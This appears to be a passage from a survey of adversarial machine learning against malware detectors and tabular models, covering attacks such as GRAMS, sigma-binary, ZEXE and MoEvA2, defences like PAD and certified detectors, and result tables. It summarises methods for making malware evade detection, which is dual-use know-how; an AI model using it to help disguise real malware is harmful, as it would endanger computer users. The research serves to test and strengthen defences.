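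A search that flips one attribute at a time can need hundreds of flips to reach a local optimum. GRAMS flips several at once and adjusts the number, k, during the search.

1. Start with k = 8 and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Set the slopes of the program's original attributes to zero, so that the search can't remove them.
3. Flip the k attributes with the largest slopes.
4. If the loss has risen, keep the result and double k. If not, undo the flips and halve k.
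5. Repeat until even a single flip brings no improvement.

If flipping 8 and then 16 more attributes raises the loss but flipping another 32 doesn't, the search tries 16, then 8, and so on. It uses the gradient only to choose which flips to try, and accepts them only if they raise the loss on an actual binary vector. Because it doesn't test the flips in a group separately, it can accept one that lowers the loss along with several that raise it. When GRAMS stops, it has tried only the remaining flip ranked highest by the gradient. Another single flip might still raise the loss, so the end point may not even be a local optimum.

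Verwer and colleagues therefore added two kinds of randomness. One version repeatedly multiplies the slopes by random numbers and flips between 1 and 20 attributes. After ten of these jumps in a row bring no improvement, it runs the basic search again. The other version restarts the search ten times from artificial vectors that resemble benign programs. The team generated each attribute at random, using its frequency in benign programs, and kept the vectors that at least three of five hardened networks classified as benign. Restarts from uniformly random vectors had worked poorly.

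Before the contest, the team tested the attacks on networks trained against different attacks. The figures are again percentages of malicious programs missed.

| Training | No attack | Random rounding | GRAMS | GRAMS with jumps | GRAMS with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rounding | 7.2 | 8.0 | 42.4 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Bit gradient ascent | 6.3 | 19.9 | 53.8 | 62.9 | 90.8 |
| GRAMS | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 22.2 |
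| GRAMS with jumps | 8.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 16.0 |

Random rounding, the best defence of 2018, seemed almost perfect when tested with its own attack, but it failed on up to 64% of the malware under stronger attacks. Most of its apparent robustness was due to the weak search used to test it. Restarting the search also found many evasions that the basic search had missed, even on the network trained against that basic search.

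### The results of the challenge

Only nine teams took part, submitting four attacks and five defences. GRAMS won the attack track and tied for first place in the defence track. The organisers also ran older attacks on the submitted detectors, using full knowledge of each detector. The table gives the percentage of malicious programs that each detector missed.

| Detector | Unaltered programs | Best older attack, white-box | GRAMS attack | Elastic-net attack |
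|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 6.9 | 99.9 | 93.9 | 84.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 5.8 | 6.3 | 44.3 | 29.6 |
| Random choice among attacks in training | 6.8 | 8.5 | 27.2 | 6.2 |
| GRAMS with jumps | 8.0 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Non-negative network, small | 10.8 | 10.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Non-negative network, large | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

GRAMS evaded the mixture of experts seven times as often as white-box attacks did, although its designers had never seen that detector. This suggests weak white-box attacks or gradient masking. The other two entries used generative networks, which learn to produce altered vectors. They evaded the ordinary network at least 94% of the time, but evaded every defended network 0.0% of the time. Some of the vectors they produced, such as one made up entirely of 1s, were far from any real program.

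Several attacks did worse than leaving the malware unaltered, especially against the non-negative networks. These networks have no negative weights, so raising an input can never lower the score for "malicious". An attacker who may only add attributes therefore can't make a program look safer. If the detector catches the original program, it also catches all 2ⁿ permitted versions, and proving this doesn't require an exact solver. The challenge ranked attacks by their lowest evasion rate against any defence. Verwer and colleagues point out that a team submitting unaltered malware would have won, with a rate of 5.4% compared with 2.0% for GRAMS.

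The guarantee reduces accuracy, because a non-negative network can't count any attribute as evidence that a program is harmless. On unaltered programs, the large non-negative network had an F1 score of 0.883, compared with 0.905 for the GRAMS defence. The F1 score combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Verwer and colleagues still suggest that someone protecting real computers might prefer the non-negative network. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) develops the same property, known as monotonicity, into a general way of building detectors.

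In *PAD*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) object that such classifiers lose notable accuracy and protect against an attacker who only adds or only removes attributes, but not one who does both.

### The PAD defence

Li and colleagues' own defence uses two networks. One classifies programs as malicious or benign, and the other, the adversary detector, measures how unusual a program's vector is. If the first network classifies a program as benign but the second scores its vector as too unusual, the system labels the program "not sure". In a stricter mode, which the tests below use, it treats these programs as malicious. An attacker therefore has to get past both networks at once.

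The attacker maximises the classifier's loss minus a multiple of the adversary detector's score. Because that score is convex in the input, a large enough multiple can make the whole objective concave. Gradient search can then approach the global maximum, which supports a theoretical guarantee for training against such a search. But concavity alone doesn't solve the binary problem. In the two-attribute example, the attacker's objective (the negative of the score) is also concave. The attacker finds its exact maximum, and rounding the attributes to binary values then moves the solution away from it.

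Li and colleagues trained both networks against a mixture of gradient attacks that can add and remove attributes. On Malscan, a collection of Android apps, they report at least 83.45% accuracy under 27 attacks. This excludes Mimicry, an attack that copies attributes from benign apps, when the attacker can try ten or more benign apps.

### The sigma-binary attack

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, describe PAD's published result as accuracy above 83.45% under 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on the number of changes. They suspected that those attacks had used too few steps, the same settings for every detector, and crude rounding. Their own attack, sigma-binary, minimises

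max(z₁ − z₀, −κ₁) + C · max(g − τ, −κ₂) + (1/d) · Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

The first term falls as the classifier's raw score for "benign", z₀, rises above its score for "malicious", z₁. The second falls as the adversary detector's score g drops below its threshold τ. These terms stop falling once the attack reaches safety margins of κ₁ and κ₂, respectively. The last term approximates the number of changed attributes, where δᵢ is the change to attribute i and d is the total number of attributes.

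This last term penalises the small fractional changes that rounding would erase. If σ is 0.001, one full change contributes about 1 to the sum, while ten changes of 0.1 contribute about 9. Under squared straight-line distance, which Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises, the same ten changes contribute only 0.1, compared with 1 for the full change, so that attack tends to make small changes to many features.

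The search goes through these steps.

1. Take a gradient step and return each attribute to its permitted range.
2. Set the smallest changes to zero. The cut-off rises while the current vector evades both networks and falls while it doesn't.
3. Round the result and keep it if it evades with fewer changes than the best vector so far.
4. When the objective stops improving, shift the safety margins to explore both sides of the decision boundary.
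5. Repeat the whole search with different values of C, the weight on the adversary detector.

The rounding in step 3 is a small local search that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi call prioritised binary rounding. It sorts the proposed changes by size, makes them in full one at a time, and runs the detector after each, stopping as soon as the program evades detection. In the two-attribute example, it starts from (0.5, 0.5) and succeeds after one flip. With 20 proposed changes, it tests at most 20 of about a million combinations, so it can miss the smallest combination that works.

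They tested the attack on the 23,196 apps of Malscan, about half of them malicious, using the 10,000 most frequent DREBIN attributes. They set aside a fifth of the apps for testing and report attacks on 3,104 malicious ones. That number is puzzling because a random fifth would contain only about 2,300 malicious apps. Each attack took 10,000 gradient steps, with settings tuned to each detector.

A first experiment isolated the effect of rounding by taking the fractional results of two existing attacks and rounding them in different ways. The attacks were Carlini and Wagner's and sigma-zero, which tries to change few features. The table compares the success rates of the new rounding method and the better of the two older methods.

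| Detector | Carlini and Wagner, older | Carlini and Wagner, new | Sigma-zero, older | Sigma-zero, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 49.45% | 100% | 94.88% | 100% |
| Trained with random rounding | 26.10% | 68.36% | 78.64% | 85.95% |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks | 37.18% | 65.37% | 81.31% | 92.56% |
| PAD | 8.25% | 36.82% | 69.91% | 79.64% |

With the older rounding, Carlini and Wagner's attack made PAD look over 90% robust. Changing only the rounding more than quadrupled the attack's success.

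### How the eight detectors did

The full sigma-binary attack evaded PAD in 36.34% of cases with at most 10 changes and in 94.56% with no limit. The table gives its success rates against the same four detectors and the share of benign apps each wrongly flags without an attack.

| Detector | At most 10 changes | At most 50 changes | No limit | Median changes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
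| Ordinary network | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 3.13% |
| Trained with random rounding | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 10 | 6.45% |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 30 | 9.61% |
| PAD | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 13 | 10.43% |

The other four detectors each added an adversary detector to a network without adversarial training. None was usefully better than the ordinary network, since the attack evaded each more than 91% of the time with at most 10 changes and always with 50.

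Attacks designed without considering PAD's adversary detector evaded PAD only 3.32% of the time. The same type of detector without adversarial training missed 97.91% of such attacks. Most of PAD's protection therefore came from combining the detector with adversarial training, and that protection largely disappeared when attackers took the detector into account.

Better use of an old attack accounts for most of the gap between PAD's published figure and the 94.56% success rate, and the new algorithm explains only the rest. PAD's published accuracy of above 83.45% corresponds to a success rate below 16.55%, but PGD with L2 steps evaded PAD 79.90% of the time when run for 10,000 steps with tuned settings and the new rounding. Even a small choice, such as the type of step, could change the result greatly. Against the network trained on a mixture of attacks, PGD succeeded 91.75% of the time with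 L2 steps but only 32.76% with L1 steps.

The limited-change results are more informative than the unlimited ones, because an attacker who can make thousands of changes can turn a program's vector into a very different one. At limits of 10 and 50, training on a mixture of attacks protected better than PAD and caused slightly fewer false alarms. No exact solver checked the results, so the median numbers of changes may be higher than necessary. Li and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and an independent replication would be useful because the number of test apps is unexplained.

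The robust detectors also raise too many false alarms for everyday use. In a batch of 1,000 apps of which 10% are malicious, a share that *REPLICANT* treats as realistic, PAD would flag about 99 of the 100 malicious apps and about 94 of the 900 benign ones. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition in which a detector must flag no more than 1% of benign apps before the organisers test it with 25, 50 and 100 changes to apps' DREBIN attributes. None of the eight detectors in Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's study, including the ordinary network, met that standard at the settings tested.

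## From altered attributes to programs that still run

The attacks on binary attributes produce a vector, but an attacker needs a file that runs and is still malicious. Feature extraction turns a program e into the vector φ(e) that the detector receives. An attack in feature space changes φ(e) directly, on the assumption that some working program has the resulting vector.

Often no program has the feature vector that an attack produces. Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) note in *Tarallo* that φ, the map from programs to feature vectors, is generally not surjective, meaning that some vectors correspond to no program. One reason is that features depend on one another. For example, a detector might record the share of a file's bytes that has each possible value. If one value accounts for 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes, a feature-space attack might lower its share from 10% to 5% and leave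 the other shares alone, but no file has such a vector because the shares must add up to 100%. Adding 1,000 bytes with other values would lower the share to 5%, but it would also double the file's size and change the other shares.

Even when a program with the altered features exists, the attacker can't reconstruct it from those features because extraction discards too much of the file. The gradient is also computed only with respect to the features, so it doesn't show how to change the file itself.

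### The conditions a real attack must meet

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi and colleagues give a general definition of the feasible set based on four conditions. The attacker may use only available transformations, meaning changes they can make to the object. The altered program must behave like the original and look plausible to a person who inspects it. The changes must also survive any cleaning the defender does before classification.

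With the first two conditions, the attacker's problem becomes

maximise L(f(φ(T(e))), y) over sequences T of available transformations, with Sem(T(e)) = Sem(e)

where f is the detector, y is the label "malicious" and Sem stands for what a program does. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, write the condition on behaviour in this way. The problem has no bound ε because, as *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* points out, the victim never looks at the bytes of a malicious file.

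Behaviour is hard to check, since no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing. The framework of Pierazzi and colleagues includes an oracle that answers this question. Rando, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) object in *A New Formulation for Zeroth-Order Optimization of Adversarial EXEmples in Malware Detection* that the framework does not explain how to use the oracle in a search. In practice, researchers either run the altered programs in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), which takes a lot of computation, or restrict the search to transformations designed to preserve behaviour.

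Digregorio and colleagues ran the programs. They attacked two neural networks that classify a program by the sequence of system functions it calls while running. Their search uses the gradient to choose which call to add and where, and it never deletes calls. The same program can behave differently each time it runs, so an alteration computed for one recorded run may fail on the next. They therefore computed each alteration either for the longest of several recorded runs or for several runs together.

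An attack counted as successful only if the altered program evaded detection when it was run again. Success rates reached 99% on both vectors and programs, and the attack needed 27 added calls on average. However, the altered malware kept its original behaviour in only 89% of cases. An evasion rate that ignores behaviour can therefore overstate the threat, even when the researchers have built real files.

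### Searching over transformations

Without a gradient, an attacker can run a local search in which each move transforms the file. The attacker makes a change, submits the file to the detector and uses the returned score to choose the next change. The number of submissions, called queries, is a common measure of the attacker's effort.

Xu, Qi and Evans applied genetic search to malicious PDF files in 2016. A genetic search keeps a population of altered files, makes random changes to them, discards files that no longer work, and builds the next generation from the files with the best scores. Because it follows several candidates at once, one poor local optimum doesn't necessarily end the search. GAMMA, a genetic search for Windows programs, adds content taken from harmless programs. Its objective penalizes the amount of added content, with a weight λ that the attacker chooses.

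Jurečková and colleagues use MAB-Malware, which treats the choice of transformation as a multi-armed bandit problem, balancing transformations that have worked well so far against others it has hardly tried. Once a file evades detection, the search tries removing each transformation in turn and leaves out any that aren't needed. Lowd and Meek's spam search removes unneeded changes in the same way, and both methods can miss a smaller set that would also evade detection.

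Commercial products seem harder to evade than research models. Jurečková and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a combination of several such searches evaded leading antivirus products at most 15.9% of the time.

### Estimating slopes from queries

A zeroth-order method optimises a function using only its values. To apply one to Windows programs, Rando and colleagues leave the original program alone and vary only a block of added content, whose size they fix in advance. They represent this content as d real numbers and look for the change v that minimises

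F(v) = L(f(ρ(z, ξ(ψ(δ) + v))), benign)

Here z is the program, δ is the initial content, ψ turns the content into numbers, ξ turns numbers back into content, and ρ combines the content with the program. By design, every v gives a working file, so the optimisation no longer needs a condition on behaviour. However, the feasible set is smaller because the search cannot use any other kind of transformation.

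Their attack, ZEXE, estimates the slope of F by trying small moves in ℓ random directions p₁ to p_ℓ, each at right angles to the others:

g = (d/ℓ) × the sum of [(F(v + hpᵢ) − F(v)) / h] pᵢ

where h is the length of the trial move. The attack then takes a step against g. If g is very short, the search has probably reached a flat stretch or a local optimum, so it jumps to a random point instead. It also remembers the best point it has tried, including the trial moves.

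With ℓ = 5, each step takes six queries, so a budget of 1,000 queries allows about 166 steps. On average, the estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed version of F, in which each value is the mean of F over a small ball. But any single estimate is very rough. Against one detector, d was about 100,000, so an estimate from five random directions could have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.007 with the true gradient.

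Rando and colleagues tested the attack on 200 malicious Windows files against two detectors. MalConv is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. EMBER is an ensemble of boosted trees that uses 2,381 features, such as file-header information and byte counts. The table compares ZEXE with random content, GAMMA at its most successful setting, and an older zeroth-order method that doesn't explore. Every attack had 1,000 queries per file.

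| Detector | Attack | Files that evaded | Average queries to evade | Average added content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Random content | 27% | 125 | 212 KB |
| MalConv | GAMMA | 58% | 14 | 882 KB |
| MalConv | Older zeroth-order | 55% | 6 | 212 KB |
| MalConv | ZEXE | 60% | 92 | 212 KB |
| EMBER trees | Random content | 20% | 60 | 476 KB |
| EMBER trees | GAMMA | 20% | 10 | 1,514 KB |
| EMBER trees | Older zeroth-order | 13% | 13 | 476 KB |
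| EMBER trees | ZEXE | 37% | 187 | 476 KB |

On MalConv, ZEXE beats GAMMA by four files out of 200, so its main advantage there is that it adds about a quarter as much content. The difference is much clearer on the trees. The older method did worse than random content, as one would expect where the score is flat almost everywhere, and exploration nearly tripled the number of successes. The query averages cover only successful attacks, so an attack that succeeds only on easy files can look faster than it is.

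Rando and colleagues also prove a convergence result, which GAMMA lacks. As long as the search doesn't jump, it approaches a point where the smoothed objective has zero gradient. This point may be a poor local optimum, and the file there may still fail to evade detection. The proof also assumes that F has a bounded rate of change. In the experiments, however, ξ drops the fractional part of each number, so F is constant between sudden jumps. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the attack as tested, and ZEXE remains a heuristic.

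### Whether training on vectors stops real attacks

Generating attacks on real files takes so much computation that a defender would prefer to train on altered feature vectors. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) tested whether such training protects PDF detectors against realizable attacks, meaning attacks that an attacker can carry out on actual malware. The training had limited effect on detectors that use a document's structure, but it worked on detectors that use its content.

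The researchers then identified conserved features, which an attacker cannot change on their own without breaking the malicious function. Adding this information to the feature-space model significantly improved both kinds of detector. In the notation used for binary attributes, the feasible set becomes

S(x) = all vectors x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every conserved feature i

A small example shows how this can help. Suppose a malicious file has the vector (1, 1, 0), harmless files have the vector (0, 0, 1), and the malware can't work without the first feature. An unrestricted attack can turn the malicious vector into (0, 0, 1). Training on that result puts the same vector in both classes, so no classifier can label both correctly. If the first feature has to stay at 1, the closest the attack can come is (1, 0, 1), which the classifier can learn to detect by relying on the first feature.

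Feature-space training also made detectors robust to several realizable attacks, whereas detectors tuned to one such attack generalised less well. A vector-based attack model can apparently prepare a detector for attacks that nobody has run yet, even if its feasible set is too large, provided that it excludes attacks that remove what the malware needs.

### Two kinds of training that did not carry over

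Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), a different team from the developers of PAD, report a much less encouraging result in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* Their detector converts each Windows file into an image and classifies the image with a network originally trained on photographs. To adapt to drift, the gradual change in malware that makes old training data less useful, the detector trains each month on older labelled files and 500 recent ones. The researchers then test it on the following month's malware.

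The team attacked this detector with white-box PGD and with MalGuise. PGD could slightly change every pixel of the image, but it didn't produce a program. MalGuise altered the files themselves with transformations meant to preserve behaviour, and it used only the detector's score to guide the attack. It chose the transformations by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores sequences of moves and spends more trials on promising branches. In these tests it ran 40 trials at each of six levels and committed to the best change before moving to the next level, so it couldn't undo an early choice that later proved poor.

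The table gives the average success rate of each attack. PGD could change each pixel by up to 2/255 in both the attack and training.

| Training attack | Files altered in training | PGD success | Tree-search success | Loss in detection of unaltered malware | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 13% | – | 0.24 h |
| PGD | Old and recent | 2–5% | No consistent improvement | Up to 8 points | 0.9–1.1 h |
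| Tree search | Recent only | 100% | 5% | Up to 4 points | 0.76 h |
| Tree search | Old and recent | 100% | 3% | 32–44 points | 18.4 h |

Training against PGD left the detector about as vulnerable to the tree search as before, and sometimes more so, while training against the tree search gave no protection against PGD. Networks trained against PGD also lost much of their protection when the attack used a larger bound than in training. At a threshold that wrongly flags 2% of harmless files, 70% of the files attacked at 8/255 evaded one of the better networks trained at 2/255, compared with 9% for a network trained at 8/255.

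The shapes of the two feasible sets help explain this. The PGD ball contains small changes to all pixels, while altering a file makes large changes in a few places. A byte that changes from 0 to 200 lies far outside a ball of radius 8/255, so training on the ball never covers it. In the PDF study's models, attackers could change features outright, which may be why its training helped against real attacks. The two studies also differ in file type, features and detectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

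The 100% and 13% figures are not directly comparable, because PGD's images generally match no working program and so show little about what a malware author could do. The 13% may be too low. The team's tree search succeeded over 90% of the time against MalConv, and they suggest that the image network barely reacts to small, local changes, which leaves the search with a weak signal. The test also used only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught, which favours files that are hard to disguise.

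### Retraining on real files

Jurečková and colleagues trained random forests against MAB-Malware in repeated rounds. In each round the attacker alters the training malware to evade the current detector, and the defender retrains on the original files and all the altered ones so far. Like RAD for spam filters, the method keeps its old examples.

In separate tests on three malware families, ordinary detectors and those retrained only once were often vulnerable, with evasion rates of up to 90%. After repeated rounds of retraining, the rates fell to between 0 and 1.89%, and the attacker needed up to about 100 times as many queries per success.

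However, the same search produced both the training examples and the test attacks. Random rounding also looked like a nearly perfect defence in the binary case until Verwer and colleagues tried other searches. The PDF study's finding about detectors tuned to a single attack is another reason to expect less protection against a different search. The rise in queries is still useful, since a defender may be able to limit or notice them.

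### Certificates that cover every permitted change

A certified detector comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change its decision. Exact solvers produce such proofs for small networks, one input at a time, but proofs for malware detectors need limits that match what attackers can do to files.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* defines the limit by a set M of transformations. Write P ≤ P′ if an attacker can turn program P into P′ with transformations from M. The certificate requires two properties:

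if P ≤ P′, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) in every feature

if u ≤ v in every feature, then f(u) ≤ f(v)

The transformations then cannot lower the score for "malicious", however many the attacker uses. This extends the non-negative networks' guarantee from vectors to real files.

The difficult part is finding features that attackers can only increase. The paper proposes 40 hand-picked features, while the EMBER set has thousands. They include the number of functions a program imports, which an attacker can easily increase but can't easily reduce without the source code. The share of each byte value in a file doesn't qualify, because adding other bytes lowers it. The certificate therefore covers attackers who modify finished files, but not those who have the source code. It also doesn't protect against malware that the detector misses in its original form.

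The paper also proves a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to one whose score can only rise as suitably processed features increase. In principle, then, the restriction need not reduce accuracy. But the proof builds those features from the robust detector's own output, so it doesn't help a developer who doesn't already have a robust detector.

A second method, ERDALT, learns the processing from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces one system function with another that does the same job, the first function's count falls by 1 and the second's rises by 1. Neither count is safe by itself, but their sum doesn't change. ERDALT looks for combinations like this that no known attack can lower. Its guarantee holds only if the training data include every change that the attacker's transformations can make to the features; otherwise, its robustness is empirical.

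The paper describes the loss in detection as limited, though it acknowledges that an earlier detector of this type lost a significant amount.

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) use randomized smoothing instead. Their detector makes 50 randomly altered copies of a program's feature vector, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They divide the 2,381 EMBER features into groups of about 50. In training, they keep 80% of the groups in each copy, set the others to zero, and add random noise to a tenth of the remaining features. They use the share of copies that vote for the winning class, with an allowance for sampling error, to calculate a radius within which the decision is supposed to stay the same.

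Deleting groups can support a proof because an attack has no effect on a copy that omits every altered group. Suppose each copy keeps only 10% of the groups and the classifier labels all 50 copies "malicious". Then, with 95% confidence, it would label at least about 93% of all possible copies "malicious". An attacker who changes one group can affect at most 10% of the copies, so the classifier would still label at least about 83% "malicious".

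The argument fails if each copy keeps 80% of the groups, because changing one group could then affect 80% of the copies and might leave only 13% voting "malicious". The noise doesn't fix this, since it leaves nine tenths of the remaining features unchanged. If voting uses the same proportions as training, the vote alone can't guarantee that the decision stays the same after even one feature changes. A valid certificate would need some further assumption about the classifier.

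Giri and colleagues report that smoothing made the detector more robust to files altered by an automatic rewriting tool, which is useful evidence whether or not the certificate holds. But smoothing requires 50 classifications per decision instead of one, and *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* notes that an earlier use of it on Windows malware significantly lowered accuracy.

The radius is also measured in feature changes rather than program changes. One transformation of a file can alter the byte counts, the file size and many other features at once. To use the certificate against real attacks, a defender would have to show that every transformation available to the attacker keeps the feature vector within the radius.

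## Tables that mix numbers and categories

In a program file, few of the links between features are easy to write down. In a loan application or a summary of network traffic, many of them are explicit rules. A total must equal its parts, an average can't exceed a maximum, and the purpose of a loan must be one of the options on the form. An attacker can therefore search among feature vectors and check each one against the rules. The feasible set is

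S(x) = all records x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε that meet every rule

In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) wrote out such rules for several datasets. Their loan data, from the American company Lending Club, have 47 features and ten rules that link features. The lender controls 19 of the features. CTU-13, a dataset of ordinary network traffic and traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers), has 756 features and 360 rules.

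### One loan record

Suppose an applicant would repay £12,000 over 24 months, at £500 a month. The lender's model divides the instalment by £1,000 and the total by £20,000, so it receives v = 0.5 and u = 0.6. It computes the score

0.1 + 4(v − 0.5) − 2(u − 0.6)

and rejects the loan if the score is positive. The term is fixed, so the total must be 24 times the instalment, or u = 1.2v in scaled values. Neither value may change by more than 0.1. A PGD step of 0.05 lowers the instalment and raises the total.

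| Record | Instalment | Total | 24 instalments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | £500 | £12,000 | £12,000 | 0.10 |
| After one PGD step | £450 | £13,000 | £10,800 | −0.20 |
| After repairing the total | £450 | £10,800 | £10,800 | 0.02 |
| A valid adversarial example | £420 | £10,080 | £10,080 | −0.03 |

The model approves the record after the PGD step, but a simple check would expose it because the payments don't add up. Changing the total to £10,800 makes them add up, but it undoes enough of the gain that the model rejects the loan again. Changing the instalment to £542 instead raises the score to 0.17, which is worse for the attacker than the original score.

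Taking a second step of 0.03 from the repaired record and repairing it again gives the valid adversarial example in the last row. A second step of 0.05 is too large because it lowers the instalment to £400, and the repair then sets the total to £9,600, which is 0.12 below the original after scaling. Clipping the total back to £10,000 breaks the rule again.

Clipping works for images because each pixel has its own interval, but rules that link the columns of a table can make the feasible set non-convex. For example, a loan's total repayment might have to equal its monthly payment times its term in months. Payments of £500 over 24 months and £300 over 48 months are then both valid, with totals of £12,000 and £14,400. The record halfway between them has a payment of £400, a term of 36 months and a total of £13,200, which is invalid because 36 payments of £400 make £14,400.

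Gradient steps can also make categories invalid. Models often receive a category in one-hot form, with one column per option, set to 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. A small step leaves fractions in these columns, as it does with binary malware features. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applies HopSkipJump, a black-box attack designed for images, to network data. The attack, which uses only the predicted class, produced values as high as 247,739 for a category that records the state of a connection. A constrained version kept the category valid and took little extra time.

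### Turning rules into penalties

Simonetto and colleagues turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when a record meets the rule and grows the further the record is from meeting it.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a = b | \|a − b\| |
| a is one of several allowed values | Distance to the nearest allowed value |
| Both of two rules hold | Sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules holds | Smaller of their penalties |

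Their constrained PGD (C-PGD) then maximises

L(x′, y) − the sum of all penalties

It uses the gradients of the convex penalties only, and a repair step deals with the other rules.

How well this works depends on the weight of the penalty. In the loan example, the penalty is |u − 1.2v|, and the attacker minimises the score plus the weight times this penalty. With a weight of 1, lowering the instalment and raising the total still reduces this sum, so the record drifts further from the rule. With a weight of 3, gradient steps lower both values whenever the total is too high, which leads towards valid adversarial examples. With a weight of 4, they lower the total but raise the instalment, and sign-based steps move back and forth across the rule without making progress.

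The published version of C-PGD gives every penalty a weight of 1. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) adjusts the weights during the search, using the standard method of augmented Lagrange multipliers. It reports gains of 2.9% to 47.9% in success rate over the strongest competing method.

### Evolving a population of records

The other attack in the 2021 paper, MoEvA2 (later MOEVA), is a genetic search like those used on PDF and Windows files. It needs the model's output score but no gradient, so it also works on tree ensembles. It minimizes the score for the correct class, the distance from the original and the total penalty as three separate objectives.

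1. Start with many copies of the original record, which meets every rule.
2. Combine pairs of records by swapping blocks of their feature values.
3. Randomly change some features that the attacker controls, within their permitted ranges.
4. Compare all the records on the three objectives, and keep those that no other record beats.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of generations.

One record beats another if it is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. In the loan example, the original has the smallest distance, the record after the PGD step has the lowest score, and the repaired record has a lower score than the original and no penalty. None of the three beats another, so the search can keep and combine them all, whereas a single weighted objective would rank them.

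Simonetto and colleagues tested the attacks on 4,000 loans that had not been repaid and 389 botnet records. The table gives the percentage of these records for which each attack succeeded against a neural network.

| Attack | Loans: meets the rules | Loans: fools the model | Loans: both | Botnets: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, then a solver | 2.43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 | 0 |
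| MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 | 100 |

The second attack runs PGD to the end and then uses a solver to find a nearby record that satisfies the rules. On the botnet data the solver always found one, but its changes undid the effect of PGD, and the model classified every repaired record correctly.

C-PGD also failed on the botnet data, even though plain PGD fooled the same model every time when its examples did not have to follow the rules. The researchers attribute the failure to the 360 penalties, whose gradients can point in different or opposite directions. MoEvA2 succeeded on 12.92% of the botnet records after 100 generations and on all of them after 1,000. Its success rates were lower on random forests, between 5.41% and 41.51% on four datasets.

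### Cheap steps first, then the search

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) suspected that poor design had made the gradient attack less effective. Their new version, CAPGD, adds momentum and the step-halving rule from Auto-PGD. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point, and after every step it recalculates any feature that a rule defines in terms of others.

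They tested it on data about loans, botnet traffic, web addresses (some of them phishing links) and intensive-care patients, with five kinds of neural network designed for tables. C-PGD lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 percentage points in any test, while CAPGD reduced it to 0.2% on one loan model. However, the comparison puts C-PGD at a disadvantage because its steps shrink so quickly. With ten steps, the first is a tenth of ε, and each later step is a tenth as long as the one before. If the attack scales each gradient to length 1, all ten steps together cover only about 11% of the permitted distance.

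Removing the repair that CAPGD makes after every step weakened the attack on one loan model, where accuracy under attack rose from 6.3% to 30.4%, but hardly changed accuracy on the other datasets. Removing adaptive steps raised accuracy under attack from 10.2% to 42.3% on one model of patient data.

The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD on every record, then MOEVA only on those where CAPGD failed. The table averages robust accuracy and running time over the five networks. Accuracy here covers only the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing links or bad loans.

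| Data | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 93.4% | 34.3% (3 s) | 34.8% (95 s) | 27.6% (44 s) |
| Loans | 67.7% | 18.3% (3 s) | 18.4% (70 s) | 12.9% (37 s) |
| Botnet traffic | 95.9% | 95.9% (6 s) | 65.1% (113 s) | 65.1% (128 s) |
| Patients | 76.5% | 47.3% (3 s) | 53.8% (61 s) | 45.2% (45 s) |

On web addresses and loans, the gradient attack, CAPGD, and the search did equally well on average but succeeded on different records, so CAA, which combines them, beat both. On loans, CAPGD reduced the accuracy of a network called VIME to 2.6%, compared with 24.1% for the search. The search did better against another network, TabTransformer, reducing its accuracy to 10.7%, compared with 27.1% for CAPGD. CAA's running time depends on how many records remain for the search after the gradient steps. It was five times faster than the search alone on a loan model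 whose accuracy CAPGD had reduced almost to zero, but slower on botnet traffic, where CAPGD never succeeded.

The botnet figures also depend on how long the search runs. A network called RLN kept 94.0% accuracy under CAA with 100 generations, 24.1% with 200, and 0% with 1,000. Two other networks stayed above 95% even with 1,000 generations, which may mean that they are robust or that the search still missed adversarial examples.

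When the researchers raised ε from 1 to 5 on the loan data, the robust accuracy measured with CAA rose from 38.5% to 48.9% on a network called STG. True robust accuracy can't rise with ε, because a larger ε only adds records to the feasible set. CAA must therefore have missed adversarial examples at ε = 5 that it had found at ε = 1.

### What counts as a small change

The 2021 paper's convention is to use L-infinity distance for continuous features, L1 for binary ones and L2 for a mixture. The main tests of CAA use L2 with ε = 0.5, but the changes this allows depend on how the data represent each feature.

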